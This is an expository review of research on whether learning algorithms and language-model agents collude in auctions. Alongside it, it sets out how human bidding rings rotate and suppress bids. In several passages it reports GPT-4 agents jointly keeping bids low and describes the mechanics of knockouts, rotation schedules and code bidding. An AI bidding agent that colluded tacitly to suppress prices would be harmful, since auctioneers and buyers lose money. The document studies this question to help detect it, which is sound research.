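Changing one rule at a time can mislead if a rule's effect depends on the other settings. Rawat (2026), in *Designing Auctions when Algorithms Learn to Bid*, varied ten features together, each with two settings. He chose 512 of the 1,024 possible combinations so that he could separate the effect of each feature from the others, and ran each combination twice. As in Banchio and Skrzypacz's auctions, the item was always worth 1. Each run lasted 100,000 auctions, and revenue over the last 1,000 averaged about 0.82.

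The table shows how much revenue changes when each feature is switched, averaged over all other settings. The changes are twice the published regression coefficients, except for the payment rule, where they come from the published averages.

| Change | Effect on revenue |
|---|---|
| Two bidders to four | +0.174 |
| Discount factor from 0 to 0.95 | −0.091 |
| Updating every bid to updating only the bid made | +0.073 |
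| Reserve price from 0 to 0.5 | +0.050 |
| Bidders can respond to the previous winning bid | +0.036 |
| Second-price to first-price | +0.006 (not significant) |

Increasing the number of bidders from two to four had the largest effect, raising revenue by 21 percent of its average. When everyone values the item at 1, competition should push the price close to 1 with either number of bidders, so the increase means that four bidders suppressed their bids less than two did. Revenue fell when bidders were more patient, as the theory of repeated auctions would suggest.

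Two of the results conflict with Banchio and Skrzypacz's. The payment rule made almost no difference on average, but the coefficients imply that first-price auctions raised about 0.06 more than second-price auctions when there were two bidders and about 0.05 less when there were four.

Updating every estimate also lowered revenue, whereas in Banchio and Skrzypacz's simulations it almost eliminated low bids. The results still conflict when only first-price auctions are compared, where the coefficients imply a loss of about 0.035. Rawat's bidders began by bidding entirely at random and explored for most of the run, and half of them gave no weight to future profit. Any of these differences could matter, so the benefit of revealing bids seems to depend on how the algorithm learns.

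Rawat also tested bandit algorithms, which estimate only the immediate reward from each action. When two of them bid and their values changed every auction, first-price auctions raised less revenue than second-price auctions. Adding bidders increased revenue here too, but with changing values that would happen even under perfect competition. For uniform private values, going from two bidders to four raises competitive revenue from 1/3 to 3/5.

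The ranking reversed with pacing algorithms, which spread an advertiser's budget over many auctions by bidding less when spending is too fast and more when it is too slow. First-price auctions raised more revenue, by roughly 9 percent of the average with one pacing algorithm and 25 percent with another. Moving from tight to loose budgets had a much larger effect, raising revenue by 94 and 72 percent of the average, respectively.

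Low bids caused by a tight budget can look just like collusion in the auctioneer's records. Rawat therefore uses "bid suppression" to mean the shortfall in revenue, without claiming that the bidders coordinated. An auctioneer that mistook one cause for the other might switch to the auction format that makes its problem worse.

### Learning bidders that compete

Some learning algorithms reach the competitive benchmark in first-price auctions. *Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions* simulated 10 million auctions among three bidders that drew new private values before each one. Each bidder ran a separate bandit algorithm for each possible value and learned only from its own results. Bids moved close to the equilibrium with all three algorithms tested, even when bidders used different algorithms.

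These bidders maximized return on investment, which is profit divided by the price paid, because advertisers often judge campaigns that way. This objective lowers bids even without collusion. With three bidders, values uniform between 0 and 1 and a reserve price of 0.05, the paper's formulas give an equilibrium bid of 0.51 for a bidder with a value of 1, whereas a bidder maximizing profit would bid 0.67. Low revenue in first-price auctions could therefore result from the objective advertisers give their software.

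The private values probably explain much of the contrast with Banchio and Skrzypacz. When values change every auction, a rival's bids change too, so two bidders rarely bid the same amount for long enough to compare 0.30 with 0.35. The third bidder and the use of bandit algorithms, which put no weight on future profit, may also contribute. The simulations give little reason to expect competition when the same two bidders value every item equally, and *Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions* explicitly does not conclude that collusion is unlikely in real advertising markets.

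In *Algorithmic Collusion and the Minimum Price Markov Game*, Sadoune, Joanis and Lodi (2025) found that most algorithms also resist collusion in a simplified procurement auction. Each firm chooses either a fair price or one 30 percent higher, and the high price pays only if every firm chooses it. With two equal firms, this is a prisoner's dilemma: both earn more if they both charge the high price, but each can do better by undercutting the other. Sadoune and colleagues trained each algorithm on 100 auctions and repeated the training 100 times.

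| Algorithm, two equal firms | Both fair | Both high | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thompson sampling | 72% | 4% | 24% |
| ε-greedy | 70% | 3% | 27% |
| MAPPO | 52% | 10% | 38% |
| D3QN | 37% | 16% | 47% |
| UCB | 40% | 58% | 2% |

The first two algorithms and UCB are bandits, while MAPPO and D3QN use neural networks. Only UCB usually reached the high price. The D3QN firms reached it 16 percent of the time, but this looks more like incomplete learning than coordination, because two firms that independently chose the fair price 61 percent of the time would produce almost exactly the same results.

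The UCB firms almost always chose the same price as each other. UCB picks the action with the highest optimistic estimate and doesn't experiment at random, so two copies that receive the same payoffs tend to move together. They learn that the high price earns more without often seeing what happens when one undercuts. Rawat cites a 2024 proof by Douglas and colleagues that bandit algorithms without randomness always end up colluding in repeated games. When Sadoune and colleagues used five UCB firms with unequal payoffs, all five chose the high price only 8 percent of the time.

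The game also leaves out the small price steps that matter in Banchio and Skrzypacz's account. With only two prices, a firm that undercuts goes straight to the competitive price, and the firms have no slightly lower price at which to meet. A run of a hundred auctions is also very short compared with a million. The results are good evidence that learning algorithms don't collude automatically, but weaker evidence about auctions with many possible bids.

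### What researchers have checked with language models

The effect of adding bidders has the most support. Tolety found that payouts to language-model bidders fell to the competitive level as groups grew, although bidders choosing at random could cause a similar decline.

Tests of the payment rule with language models have used single auctions or private values, so they don't show whether a second-price rule would stop two bidders with the same known value from keeping bids low. No published language-model experiment appears to have varied the reserve price in that setting. Either effect may not carry over from Q-learning to language models, since the better payment rule in Rawat's results changed with the algorithm.

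Each GPT-4 agent saw the bid that would have been enough to win, which is the kind of feedback that made Banchio and Skrzypacz's bidders compete. The feedback alone did not determine whether the GPT-4 agents competed, because they bid almost their full value under one prompt but together kept 23 percent of the item's value as profit under the other. Fish and colleagues ran no auctions without the feedback, so it may still have raised bids that would otherwise have been even lower.

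## Are low bids by language models collusion, or do they have another cause?

The published auction results cannot show whether language models' low bids are collusion. In the narrow sense, bidders collude when each keeps its bids low because it expects the other to react to a higher one. But a model might also bid low by default, because of a hint in its prompt, or because it never found a more profitable bid. Two copies of one model might also bid alike only because they are copies.

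To separate these causes, experimenters have to vary a condition, such as how the rival behaves or whether more auctions will follow, and see how the bids change. In their auctions, Fish and colleagues varied only the item's value and one reminder in the prompt. Most of the evidence on the other causes comes from different kinds of auction, and often from different models.

### A habit of bidding below value

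A model that habitually bids 15 percent below its value for an item will do so even in a single auction, where a low bid can't protect later profits. Shah and colleagues told each bidder in their private-value auctions that it could bid only once.

With three bidders, the benchmark bid is two thirds of a bidder's value in the first-price auctions and the full value in the second-price auctions. A second-price bidder that bids below its value doesn't pay a lower price when it wins, and it risks losing an auction it would have profited from winning.

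In the table, the average error is the average distance between a bid and the benchmark, as a percentage of the average benchmark bid. The other two columns count only bids more than 2 percent away from the benchmark.

| Bidders | First-price: average error | First-price: share of errors that were too high | Second-price: average error | Second-price: share of errors that were too low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
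| Humans | 25% | 68% | 6% | 8% |
| GPT-4o | 28% | 86% | 9% | 81% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 24% | 98% | 10% | 33% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 27% | 90% | 3% | 100% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.1% | no errors | 0.2% | one error, too low |
| Llama-3-8B | 38% | 18% | 55% | 94% |

The human figures are rougher than the others. Shah and colleagues reconstructed them from the summary statistics of older experiments, which had five bidders instead of three.

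GPT-4o seems to bid below its value out of habit, whether or not the auction rules reward this. Its average error implies that its first-price bids averaged at most 85 percent of value, and its bids in a separate set of second-price auctions averaged 88 percent. It is unlikely to be imitating human bidders, who usually bid too much in second-price auctions.

Other models adjusted more to the rules. Claude 3.5 Haiku bid at most 83 percent of its value in first-price auctions but, on average, slightly more than its value in second-price auctions. GPT-5-mini bid almost exactly the right amount in both.

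A habit of bidding low, like GPT-4o's, would look like collusion in the auction that Fish and colleagues used. Two bidders who each bid 85 percent of a shared value v would earn 0.075v each, about two thirds of what the A1 agents earned. However, the A2 agents ran on the same version of GPT-4 and bid almost their full value, so one reminder was enough to override any such habit. Nobody has published single-auction results for that version of GPT-4 in the same setting.

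A model might also bid low because it uses a formula meant for a different kind of auction. Under the formula for private values, each of two bidders bids half its value. The prompt in the Fish auctions did not say that the bidders shared a value, so an agent could reasonably have used this formula, and its bids would have looked like severe suppression.

This makes the results of adding bidders harder to interpret. If all bidders bid a fixed 15 percent below their value, a larger group would bid just as low as a smaller one. Tolety found that payouts to language-model bidders returned to the competitive level as groups grew, which is evidence against a fixed discount. But bidders who knew the size of the group and used the private-value formula would also bid more competitively in larger groups. A better test would be to tell the agents that they share a value and compare their bids in a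 single auction with their bids in a long series.

### Caution about an item of uncertain value

Low bids can also be sensible when nobody knows what the item is worth. In a common-value auction, such as one for an oil field, the item is worth the same to everyone, but each bidder has only an estimate of that value. The bidder with the highest estimate tends to win, and that estimate is probably too high.

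Suppose each bidder's estimate of the item's value can be wrong by up to $10 in either direction, with all errors equally likely. The highest of four estimates is too high by $6 on average, and the highest of seven by $7.50. Bidders who don't allow for this tend to lose money when they win, which economists call the winner's curse.

Language models make this mistake. In Shah and colleagues' first-price auctions, winners built on GPT-4o lost an average of $2.54 with four bidders and $5.55 with seven. With seven bidders, no winner made a profit. Shah and colleagues cite a 1986 experiment by Kagel and Levin in which human winners lost about $1.68 with four bidders and $3.68 with seven. The auctions differed, so the amounts aren't directly comparable, but losses grew with the number of bidders in both. Even GPT-5-mini, which was almost perfect with private values, made substantial errors.

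*How LLMs Reshape Equilibrium* (2026) reports a similar weakness in ChatGPT and DeepSeek, which bid against simulated humans rather than real people. When their estimates were high, both models shaded their bids somewhat but still bid too aggressively and suffered from the winner's curse. When their estimates were low, they made little allowance for the item being worth more.

The models overpaid less when they could see the results of earlier auctions, so falling bids in a series of common-value auctions could mean that bidders are learning not to overpay. The level at which bids stop falling is more informative than the decline itself. Bids should level off near the competitive benchmark if bidders are only correcting a mistake, and below it if they are colluding.

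A bid that differs from the benchmark could be a sensible response to a rival's poor bidding. *How LLMs Reshape Equilibrium* found that the equilibrium bid may not be the most profitable one against language models that bid aggressively.

In the Fish auctions, each agent was told exactly what the item was worth to it, so caution about the item's value can't explain the low bids. It could explain low bids in auctions for oil rights or advertising space, where bidders are uncertain of the value.

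### A hint in the prompt

An agent might take the A1 prompt's reminder about low bids as advice and bid less without considering how its rival would respond. If both agents did this, both would gain from the low bids even though neither was cooperating.

Wording alone can change a model's bids. Without changing the rules of a second-price auction, Shah and colleagues asked models to think of their sealed bid as the price at which they would drop out of a rising auction. GPT-4o's bids went from an average of 11.8 percent below value to 6.2 percent below, while Gemini 2.0 Flash's went from 5.0 to 9.3 percent below. Because there were no later auctions, neither change could be a response to expected retaliation.

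A hint can also change a model's behavior without telling it anything new. In the pricing experiments, one prompt reminded agents that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales. Fish and colleagues gave each prompt to new agents and asked them whether this was true, and all 20 answers from each group were yes. The reminder therefore probably changed what the agents paid attention to rather than what they knew. Fish and colleagues do not report the same check for bidders, but the two auction reminders are at least as obvious.

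The sellers' written plans contain some evidence of strategic thinking, but it is hard to separate from the effect of wording. Of 88,419 sentences in those plans, 239 mentioned a price war, and 221 of these were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. Fish and colleagues raised prices by inserting certain sentences into an agent's notes, but those sentences also contained advice, such as avoiding drastic price drops. The agent may have raised prices to avoid a price war, or it may simply have followed the advice. A cleaner test would insert only a factual statement, for example that the rival had matched every previous price cut.

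An auctioneer could reply that low bids reduce its revenue whatever their cause, and it did collect 22 percent less from A1 agents than from A2 agents. This is a good argument for measuring outcomes, as Fish and colleagues' broad definition of collusion does.

The reason agents bid low affects how long the low bids would last. If an agent bids $7.70 for a $10 item only because its prompt praises low bids, a rival can bid $7.71 every time and keep nearly all the profit. The losing firm would soon want a different prompt. If the agent instead responds to a higher bid by bidding competitively for a while, the rival has much less to gain, and both firms may be content to keep their prompts.

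Low bids caused by the prompt could last longer if competing firms bought the same bidding software with the same built-in instructions. The auctioneer's best remedy would then be to get those instructions changed, but rewording might have little effect on agents that had learned to retaliate.

### Failing to find the better bid

Two agents that tie at a low bid may not have learned that either could do better by bidding a cent more. The low bids would then result from a failure to learn rather than from cooperation, although the auctioneer would lose just as much.

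Language models can fail at pricing problems even without a rival. GPT-4 passed a single-seller pricing test, but GPT-3.5, Claude 2.1, Claude Instant and Llama 2 failed it in every run. GPT-4's success makes it less likely that the model is generally unable to learn from results. It doesn't show that GPT-4 could find the best bid in an auction, where the best bid depends on what the rival does.

The later pricing runs with GPT-5.2 showed that better models don't necessarily price more competitively. Poor learning is a less likely explanation for high prices when the model is newer, though it is still possible. Comparing older and newer models would also be useful for auctions, since GPT-5-mini can already find the competitive bid in a single auction when it knows the rules.

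Existing records could also help identify the cause if they were used to compare the first and last 50 auctions of a run. Bids should rise if the agents were slowly learning to compete, and stay low if each agent expected the other to retaliate against a higher bid. The published averages don't show which happened. Bids that stayed low would still be ambiguous, because an agent could also have stopped learning or exploring too early.

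### Experiments that would separate the causes

Three controls would help most, but no published study appears to have run them in repeated first-price auctions between language models that share a known value.

The simplest test is a one-shot auction, in which an agent gets the same prompt and item as before but is told that there will be no further auctions. An agent that had been bidding low to avoid retaliation should now bid close to the item's value. However, an agent with no past results might bid low out of ignorance. A better test would be to show two copies of the agent the record from an existing run and tell only one of them that the next auction is the last. Any consistent difference between their bids would come from what they expected to happen later.

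Another control is to have the agent bid against a program with fixed bids. If the program always bids $7.70 for a $10 item, the best response is $7.71. An agent that fears retaliation might never try it, so the record it sees should include earlier auctions in which the program lost and still bid $7.70 the next time. If an agent finds $7.71 here but keeps tying with another language model, it can evidently outbid its rival, and its restraint would be much better evidence of collusion than a low average bid.

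The third is a forced deviation. The experimenter rewinds a run to a point where both agents are bidding about $7.70, makes one of them bid $8.50 once, and then lets both continue normally. Several unaltered reruns from the same point would show how much the bids vary by chance.

An agent that raises its bid after losing may not be punishing its rival. If it lost to a bid of $8.50, it might bid $8.51 simply to win the next auction. A bid of $9.90 would look more like punishment, because it gives up profit the agent could have kept by bidding less. If both agents later returned to about $7.70, the case for collusion would be stronger still. If they never returned, the agent might be punishing its rival permanently, or it might have learned that higher bids win.

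Such restarts are practical on a large scale. To test the price-war sentences, Fish and colleagues ran 3,024 restarts, one for each combination of 42 sessions, two agents, 12 periods and three sentences.

The table shows what each cause would predict if it acted alone. It also includes a version of the prompt with neither reminder.

| Change | Fear of retaliation | Habit | Hint in the prompt | Failure to learn |
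|---|---|---|---|---|
| The next auction is the last | Bids rise | No change | No change | No change |
| The rival always bids $7.70, even after losing | Agent bids $7.71 | Agent keeps its usual bid | Agent keeps bidding low | Agent does not settle on $7.71 |
| The prompt contains neither reminder | Low bids may continue | Low bids continue | Bids rise | Low bids may continue |
| One agent bids $8.50 once | Rival bids far more than it needs to win | No change | No change | Rival responds erratically or not at all |

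Real agents could easily combine several of these causes. A hint might push bids down at first, and the threat of retaliation might then keep them low. Removing the hint would still raise bids, just as it would if the hint were the only cause, so no single row of the table would be enough to identify the cause.

### Two bidders on the same model

Bidders that run on the same model might tend to bid high or low in the same auctions, which can cost the auctioneer money even if no bidder lowers its average bid.

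Suppose each of two bidders makes bids that are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so that each averages 1/2.

| How the bids are related | Average of the higher bid |
|---|---|
| Always identical | 1/2 |
| Independent | 2/3 |
| Exactly opposed, so that one bids x and the other 1 − x | 3/4 |

If the bids are identical, a second bidder doesn't help the auctioneer. If they are independent, one bidder will often bid high when the other bids low. If they are opposed, one bidder always bids high when the other bids low, and the higher bid is never below 1/2.

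After their strictest adjustment for the item's features, Xu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.053 between agents on the same model at a temperature of 0.3. They found almost no correlation between agents on different models after the same adjustment.

The correlation depends on how many of the six features are accounted for. When Xu and colleagues accounted for only two, it was 0.110 for bidders using the same model and 0.023 for bidders using different models. Some of the apparent shared tendency therefore comes from two bidders responding to the same item. The correlation also varied by developer, from about 0.17 to −0.05. Many of the 20 models were small or old, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku, so newer ones could differ.

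A correlation of 0.053 would cost the auctioneer very little. As an illustration, suppose bids are spread evenly between 0 and 1, which real bids aren't. If two bidders made identical bids 5.3 percent of the time and independent ones otherwise, the higher bid would average 0.658 instead of 0.667, a drop of 1.3 percent.

Xu and colleagues give conflicting accounts of whether the correlation falls as temperature rises. In the abstract and results they report a significant decline (p = 0.002), but in their list of contributions they say the decline is not significant by the usual standard. The first statement is based on a test for a trend within each developer's models, using all the pairs of agents. The second is based on a test of only the five average correlations, one per temperature, which gives p = 0.083.

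The test with a p-value of 0.002 makes better use of the data, because a test on five averages can reach significance only if they fall in perfect order. Under the strictest adjustment, the averages are nearly in order, but the correlation rises slightly from −0.008 at a temperature of 1.0 to −0.004 at 1.4. There is reasonable evidence of an overall decline, but its size is uncertain. At four of the five temperatures, including a temperature of 0, the interval for the correlation includes zero.

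These results are consistent with bid rotation. In a rotation, one bidder bids high while the other bids low, which is the opposed pattern that gave the auctioneer the most money in the table. But the table holds each bidder's range of bids fixed, while bidders in a rotation also lower their bids.

In the earlier invented example of rotation, two bidders took turns bidding $60 and $45 for an item worth $100. Their bids were perfectly negatively correlated, but the auctioneer received only $60 each time, compared with $99 under competition. It would have received even less if both had bid $45. The auctioneer lost money because the winning bids were low, so knowing whether bids are positively or negatively correlated is not enough to tell whether it lost money.

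Xu and colleagues point out that a test that examines one bidder at a time can miss losses caused by correlation between bidders.

Xu and colleagues looked only at whether bids rose and fell together after their adjustment, so they would not have detected a shared default that gave two copies the same low average, such as bidding 80 percent of value. An experimenter could test for this by running the Fish auction with two copies of one model, two copies of another, and one of each. If both matched pairs bid low and the mixed pair competed, sharing a model would probably be part of the cause. The mixed pair might still have failed to cooperate because the two models preferred different low bids, so the experimenter would also need to check how each model bids against a fixed rival.

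## How do human cartels suppress and rotate bids?

Firms that rig bids usually talk to each other, and court records and bidding data show how they decide who wins. Their schemes also show how much two bidders who cannot talk would have to work out from bids alone.

A bidding ring is a group of bidders who agree not to compete with each other. It has to choose which member will win, stop the others from beating that member's bid, share the gain, hide the agreement and cope with bidders outside the ring. Solving one of these problems can make another worse. For example, payments between members are a good way to share the gain, but they leave evidence for prosecutors.

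### Choosing the winner

McAfee and McMillan (1992), in *Bidding rings*, compare two kinds of ring. In a strong ring, members can pay each other and keep newcomers out. They in effect auction the item among themselves, so it goes to whoever values it most. Members of a weak ring cannot pay each other, and they can do no better than submit the identical bids described earlier, which leave the winner to chance.

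A weak ring wastes profit because its members have no reason to report their values honestly, so it cannot pick the one who values the item most.

Suppose two dealers have private values that are equally likely to be anywhere between $0 and $100, and the reserve price is close to zero. Today one values the item at $90 and the other at $30. If both bid the reserve price and a coin toss picks the winner, their expected profits are $45 and $15, or $60 in total. If the first dealer were certain to win, the total would be $90, so the coin toss costs them an expected $30 in this auction.

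A private auction, called a knockout, can recover that $30. *A Study of Collusion in First-Price Auctions* (Pesendorfer, 2000) describes McAfee and McMillan's version, in which members bid for the right to represent the ring and the losers split the highest knockout bid equally. With two members and these values, each bids a third of its value in equilibrium, so the first dealer bids $30 and the second $10. The first pays the second $30, buys the item for almost nothing and keeps $60. Each is $15 better off than it would expect to be with the coin toss, and neither gains by exaggerating its value, because a higher knockout bid may mean paying too much for the right to bid.

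The table extends the example to larger rings that include every bidder. It shows the members' average combined profit on one item.

| Members | They compete | They leave the winner to chance | The highest-value member wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $33 | $50 | $67 |
| 5 | $17 | $50 | $83 |
| 10 | $9 | $50 | $91 |

Choosing the winner at random wastes a quarter of the possible profit in a ring of two and 45 percent in a ring of ten. But the ring of ten still earns more than five times what its members would earn by competing, so a ring can be worth joining even if its members don't pay each other.

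### Keeping the other members in line

After a ring chooses a winner, the other members are still tempted to underbid that winner. Contractors in the Japanese town of Kumatori, who later went on trial for rigging bids on public works, reduced this temptation by keeping the winner's bid secret from the other members and varying it unpredictably. They chose each winner by rotation, but a member who wanted to cheat had to guess how low to bid, and risked losing anyway or winning at a price that left little profit.

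A cartel scheme may give members a reason to stay loyal even in a single auction, with no later auctions in which to punish a cheat. Leyton-Brown and colleagues designed one for first-price auctions in which the auctioneer announces how many bidders are taking part. Members report their values to an organizer, and those with low values stay out. With fewer rivals, everyone who remains can bid less, which benefits outsiders as well as members at the auctioneer's expense. The scheme may fail if a member can enter a second bid under another name.

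The best-known rotation schedule comes from the American electrical-equipment conspiracy of the 1950s, whose members included General Electric and Westinghouse. The companies used a timetable nicknamed the "phases of the moon" for sealed bids on switchgear, which set when each company would bid low and when it would submit a cover bid, so they did not have to negotiate every contract separately. Companies were still tempted to cheat, and price wars interrupted the conspiracy before federal prosecutors ended it.

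### The stamp dealers' knockout

The economist John Asker (2010) studied a ring of stamp dealers who used a private knockout auction to decide which of them would bid at public auctions. Mezzetti (2013) notes in *Foundations for Research in Collusive Conduct* that the public auctions were ascending and that bidders could not easily see who else was bidding.

The ascending format protects the ring's chosen dealer because he can bid higher if another member secretly joins the bidding, so the cheat can't simply take the lot at a low price. Hidden identities weaken this protection, since the chosen dealer may not know whether a rival bid came from an outsider or a partner.

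How much the seller loses depends on who has the second-highest value, because an ascending auction stops when only one bidder is left. Suppose two ring members value a stamp at $90 and $30, and the strongest outsider values it at $20. Under competition, the price would reach about $30. If the $30 member sits out, the price stops at about $20 and the seller loses $10. If the outsider's value were $50, the price would be about $50 with or without the ring, and the seller would lose nothing. Measuring a ring's harm by everything it bought would therefore exaggerate it.

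If a losing member receives a larger payment for a higher knockout bid, members have a reason to bid more than the stamp is worth to them. The ring may then outbid an outsider who values the stamp more, and the seller of that lot would gain from the ring.

### School milk in Florida and Texas

Pesendorfer's study of school-milk contracts offers a rare comparison between a ring that made payments and one that apparently did not. Ten dairies in Florida and seven in Texas pleaded guilty to rigging the sealed-bid tenders through which school boards bought milk. The Florida collusion dated back to the late 1960s and the Texas collusion to 1975 or earlier.

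| | Florida | Texas (Dallas–Fort Worth) |
|---|---|---|
| Payments between members | Yes, according to an indictment | No evidence found |
| Contracts per year | 239 | 136 |
| Contracts that stayed with the previous winner | 41% | 79% |
| Bids per contract from ring members | 3.08 | 2.05 |
| Bids per contract from outsiders | 0.58 | 0.55 |

Two or three ring members typically bid on a contract, although the ring wanted only one of them to win. The others submitted cover bids, and the Florida indictment describes payments to a member for doing so. Every bidder had to sign a statement that it had not agreed on prices or received side payments.

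The Florida ring reportedly ran a statewide market in which members traded contracts. Because it could compensate members with money, it did not have to give each one a steady share of the work. One firm won 33 percent of the contracts in 1982, 1 percent in 1983 and 19 percent in 1984. When a ring member lost a contract it had held the year before, another member won it about 95 percent of the time.

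Texas dairies mostly kept the districts they already served. About a fifth of the ring's contracts changed hands each year, usually going to another member, and a firm that lost one district typically gained another in the same year. In 1985, for example, one firm gained four contracts and lost three, while another gained one and lost one. Market shares therefore moved much less than in Florida. Pesendorfer found that, after allowing for each firm's usual size, the variance of the shares was almost nine times as large in Florida by number of contracts and 35 times as large by revenue.

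Anyone looking for alternating winners could easily miss the Texas scheme. Members balanced their wins across districts rather than over time, so the same member would often win several auctions in a row in a single district.

### How a ring can do without payments

Pesendorfer argues that the Texas ring may have lost little by avoiding payments, because it had many contracts to share. McAfee and McMillan's result applies to one item at a time. With several items, members can reveal which contracts suit them best by ranking them. The firm that ranks a contract highest becomes the ring's bidder for it, and a coin toss settles any tie. A firm that ranked an unsuitable contract first would give up its best chance at one it preferred.

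Take two dairies and two contracts, with each dairy's cost for each contract equally likely to be anywhere from $0 to $100.

1. Half the time, the dairies rank the contracts differently. Each gets its cheaper one, at an average cost of $33.
2. Half the time, they rank them the same way. Coin tosses decide both contracts, and the average cost is $50.
3. Overall, the average cost is about $42. It would be $50 if the ring always chose at random and $33 if the cheaper dairy always won.

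Ranking just two contracts therefore closes half the gap. Pesendorfer proves that the rest of the gap disappears as the number of contracts grows, if a firm's costs on different contracts are independent. If one dairy is cheaper everywhere, its rankings don't reflect that advantage, and the ring is again choosing at random. Nobody knows what rules the Texas firms used for their swaps, so his result shows only what such a ring could achieve.

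Some evidence suggests that both rings did better than choosing their bidder at random. If a ring picks its lowest-cost member, that member can add a larger markup and still bid less than outsiders on average. Pesendorfer found that the lowest ring bids were lower on average than outsiders' bids in both states. But the ring members may have been more efficient dairies to begin with.

### Cheating and newcomers in the milk market

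The school boards made cheating on the ring easy to spot because officials read out every bid and bidder's name on the day of each tender. The tenders were spread from April to July, so a firm that undercut the ring in May could face retaliation in June. Repeated-game theory suggests that such a quick response leaves a cheat with little to gain. Pesendorfer's account describes the opportunity to punish but does not establish how often the firms had to use it.

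Neither ring controlled the whole market. Outsiders won roughly a fifth of the contracts, and they could profit by bidding just below the ring's inflated price. Transport costs limited how many outsiders could do this. A 1974 government report found that 91 percent of the milk sold in the metropolitan areas it examined came from plants within 150 miles. The rings also benefited because schools bought about as much milk whatever it cost.

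### What the buyers lost

Fines give only a rough idea of the damage. The Florida firms paid about $15 million in criminal fines, while the state's school boards awarded about $200 million in contracts from 1980 to 1989. If collusion had raised the cost of all those contracts by 8 percent, the boards would have overpaid by about as much as the firms were fined. The percentage needed to match the fines could be higher, because outsiders won some of the contracts, or lower, because the collusion had begun more than a decade earlier. The firms also paid to resolve civil cases.

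The overcharge in one market is a poor guide to the overcharge in another. Competition Policy International's *New Research on the Effectiveness of Bidding Rings* reports that, even after allowing for differences between industries, the effect on prices varied with how concentrated buyers and sellers were, how long the collusion lasted and whether it coincided with a recession.

### Silent coordination in the laboratory

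People can sometimes coordinate without this organization. Kwasnica and Sherstyuk, in *Collusion and equilibrium selection in auctions*, ran 120 laboratory markets in which the bidders, mostly students, could communicate only through their bids. Each group stayed together for up to 25 periods and did not know which would be the last.

In each period, the group bid for two items, A and B, in two simultaneous ascending auctions. Each bidder drew a new private value between 1 and 100 for each item. In some markets, a bidder who won both items also received a bonus of 50 or 101. The minimum price was 1 per item.

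Kwasnica and Sherstyuk called a market collusive if its average price was less than half of what it would have been if everyone had bid up to their value for each item separately. This standard is hard to meet, especially in markets with a bonus, where competition should push prices even higher. The table shows how many two-bidder markets met it. "Experienced" bidders are those who had taken part in an earlier session.

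| Bonus for winning both items | Inexperienced pairs | Experienced pairs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 of 30 | 10 of 18 |
| 50 | 5 of 16 | 1 of 6 |
| 101 | 0 of 16 | 2 of 11 |

Bidders colluded in 21 of the 97 two-bidder markets and in none of the 23 larger markets, nearly all of which had five bidders. Experience increased collusion most when it came from another two-bidder market. Seven of the 12 pairs with that experience and no bonus colluded. Across all 18 experienced pairs without a bonus, prices averaged 36 percent below the competitive level.

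The pairs that colluded used different methods depending on the bonus. Without a bonus, they usually took one item each. Bidders signaled which item they valued more by bidding on it first. Experienced colluders did this 82 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent expected by chance. If the second bidder then started on the other item, both could stop bidding while prices were near the minimum.

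When a bidder earns a bonus for winning both items, a pair of bidders that splits the items loses the bonus. The two items are worth about 100 together on average, so with a bonus of 50, a pair shares about 150 per period if the bidders take turns winning both items, compared with about 100 if they split them at random. In the eight collusive markets with a bonus, one bidder won both items in most periods, and Kwasnica and Sherstyuk conclude that these pairs were rotating.

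Their measure of rotation is the share of periods in which one bidder won both items at close to the minimum price. It is looser than the tests for turn-taking described earlier because it doesn't require the other bidder to win next time. The share was 54 percent in the five inexperienced markets with a bonus of 50, and 90 percent in the two experienced markets with a bonus of 101. Turn-taking is still the most plausible explanation, since a bidder who never won would have little reason to keep letting the other buy so cheaply.

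It is less clear whether fear of punishment sustained these schemes. Some bidders bid above their own values, risking a loss, usually after a rival had bid more than 5 on both items. Kwasnica and Sherstyuk see this as a possible sign of punishment, but a rival who was simply competing would also bid more than 5 on both. Of the 79 bidders who overbid in at least two periods, only one was in a collusive market. This is consistent with successful deterrence, because a threat that works doesn't have to be carried out, but it doesn't show that deterrence occurred.

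The ascending format probably made coordination easier than sealed bids would have, because a bidder could see a rival's first move, answer it and retaliate within the same auction. Kwasnica and Sherstyuk knew of no experiment that had looked for silent collusion in sealed-bid first-price auctions for several items. The closest result they cite comes from a 2000 experiment by Dufwenberg and Gneezy on simple price competition. Two sellers tended to charge more than the competitive price, while three or more came close to it.

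### Code bidding in India's vegetable auctions

Bidders can also put a message in the bid, a practice called code bidding. In 1997, the US Federal Communications Commission issued a $650,000 penalty notice to Mercury PCS, a company bidding for radio licenses, for ending its bids with digits that disclosed its strategy to rivals. In auctions of this kind, a bidder could use the last three digits to identify a license on which it would retaliate, and sending this signal cost almost nothing.

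*Analysis of Supply Information, Code Bidding, and Efficiency in Repetitive Simultaneous Ascending* (Das, Sarkar and Jadhav, 2026) looks for a subtler form of collusion in e-NAM, India's electronic market for farm produce. Traders bid openly on each lot of vegetables, and the highest bidder pays its own bid unless the seller rejects it and tries again later. The study covers eight vegetables in two West Bengal markets, where the average lot attracted only two or three bids.

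Das and colleagues propose a common reference price as the code. Suppose one trader bids 100 for the first lot and 120 for the second, and another bids 111 for both. Each wins one lot, and if both stop bidding there, they have divided the market without exchanging a message. Traders who repeatedly bid close to a recent average might keep dividing lots this way.

Das and colleagues argue that the second-highest bid for each lot should be above the average bid if traders are competing. For seven of the eight vegetables, they found that the second-highest bids tended to be lower or more spread out than the average bids, and they call this strong support for code bidding.

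But when a lot has only two bids and they differ, the second-highest is also the lowest, so it has to be below the average. In one bitter gourd auction, for example, the bids were 3,400 and 3,500 rupees, with an average of 3,450. The bitter gourd data also include a second-highest bid of zero, presumably from a lot with a single bidder. Das and colleagues concede that the pattern could be mechanical in such a thin market.

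Pointed gourd, the exception, gives their argument little support. They attribute its different result to strong competition among many bidders, but its lots averaged 2.0 bids, the fewest of the eight vegetables.

The e-NAM study also treats it as a sign of collusion that the most common price each day did not depend on how much produce had arrived. However, its statistical model already included that day's lowest and highest prices, which would absorb most of the effect of a large delivery. In a simpler analysis of the same markets, prices did fall when supply rose. The study therefore identifies a market where a few traders meet often enough to coordinate silently, but gives little evidence that they do.

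## How do the language-model patterns compare with human bid rigging?

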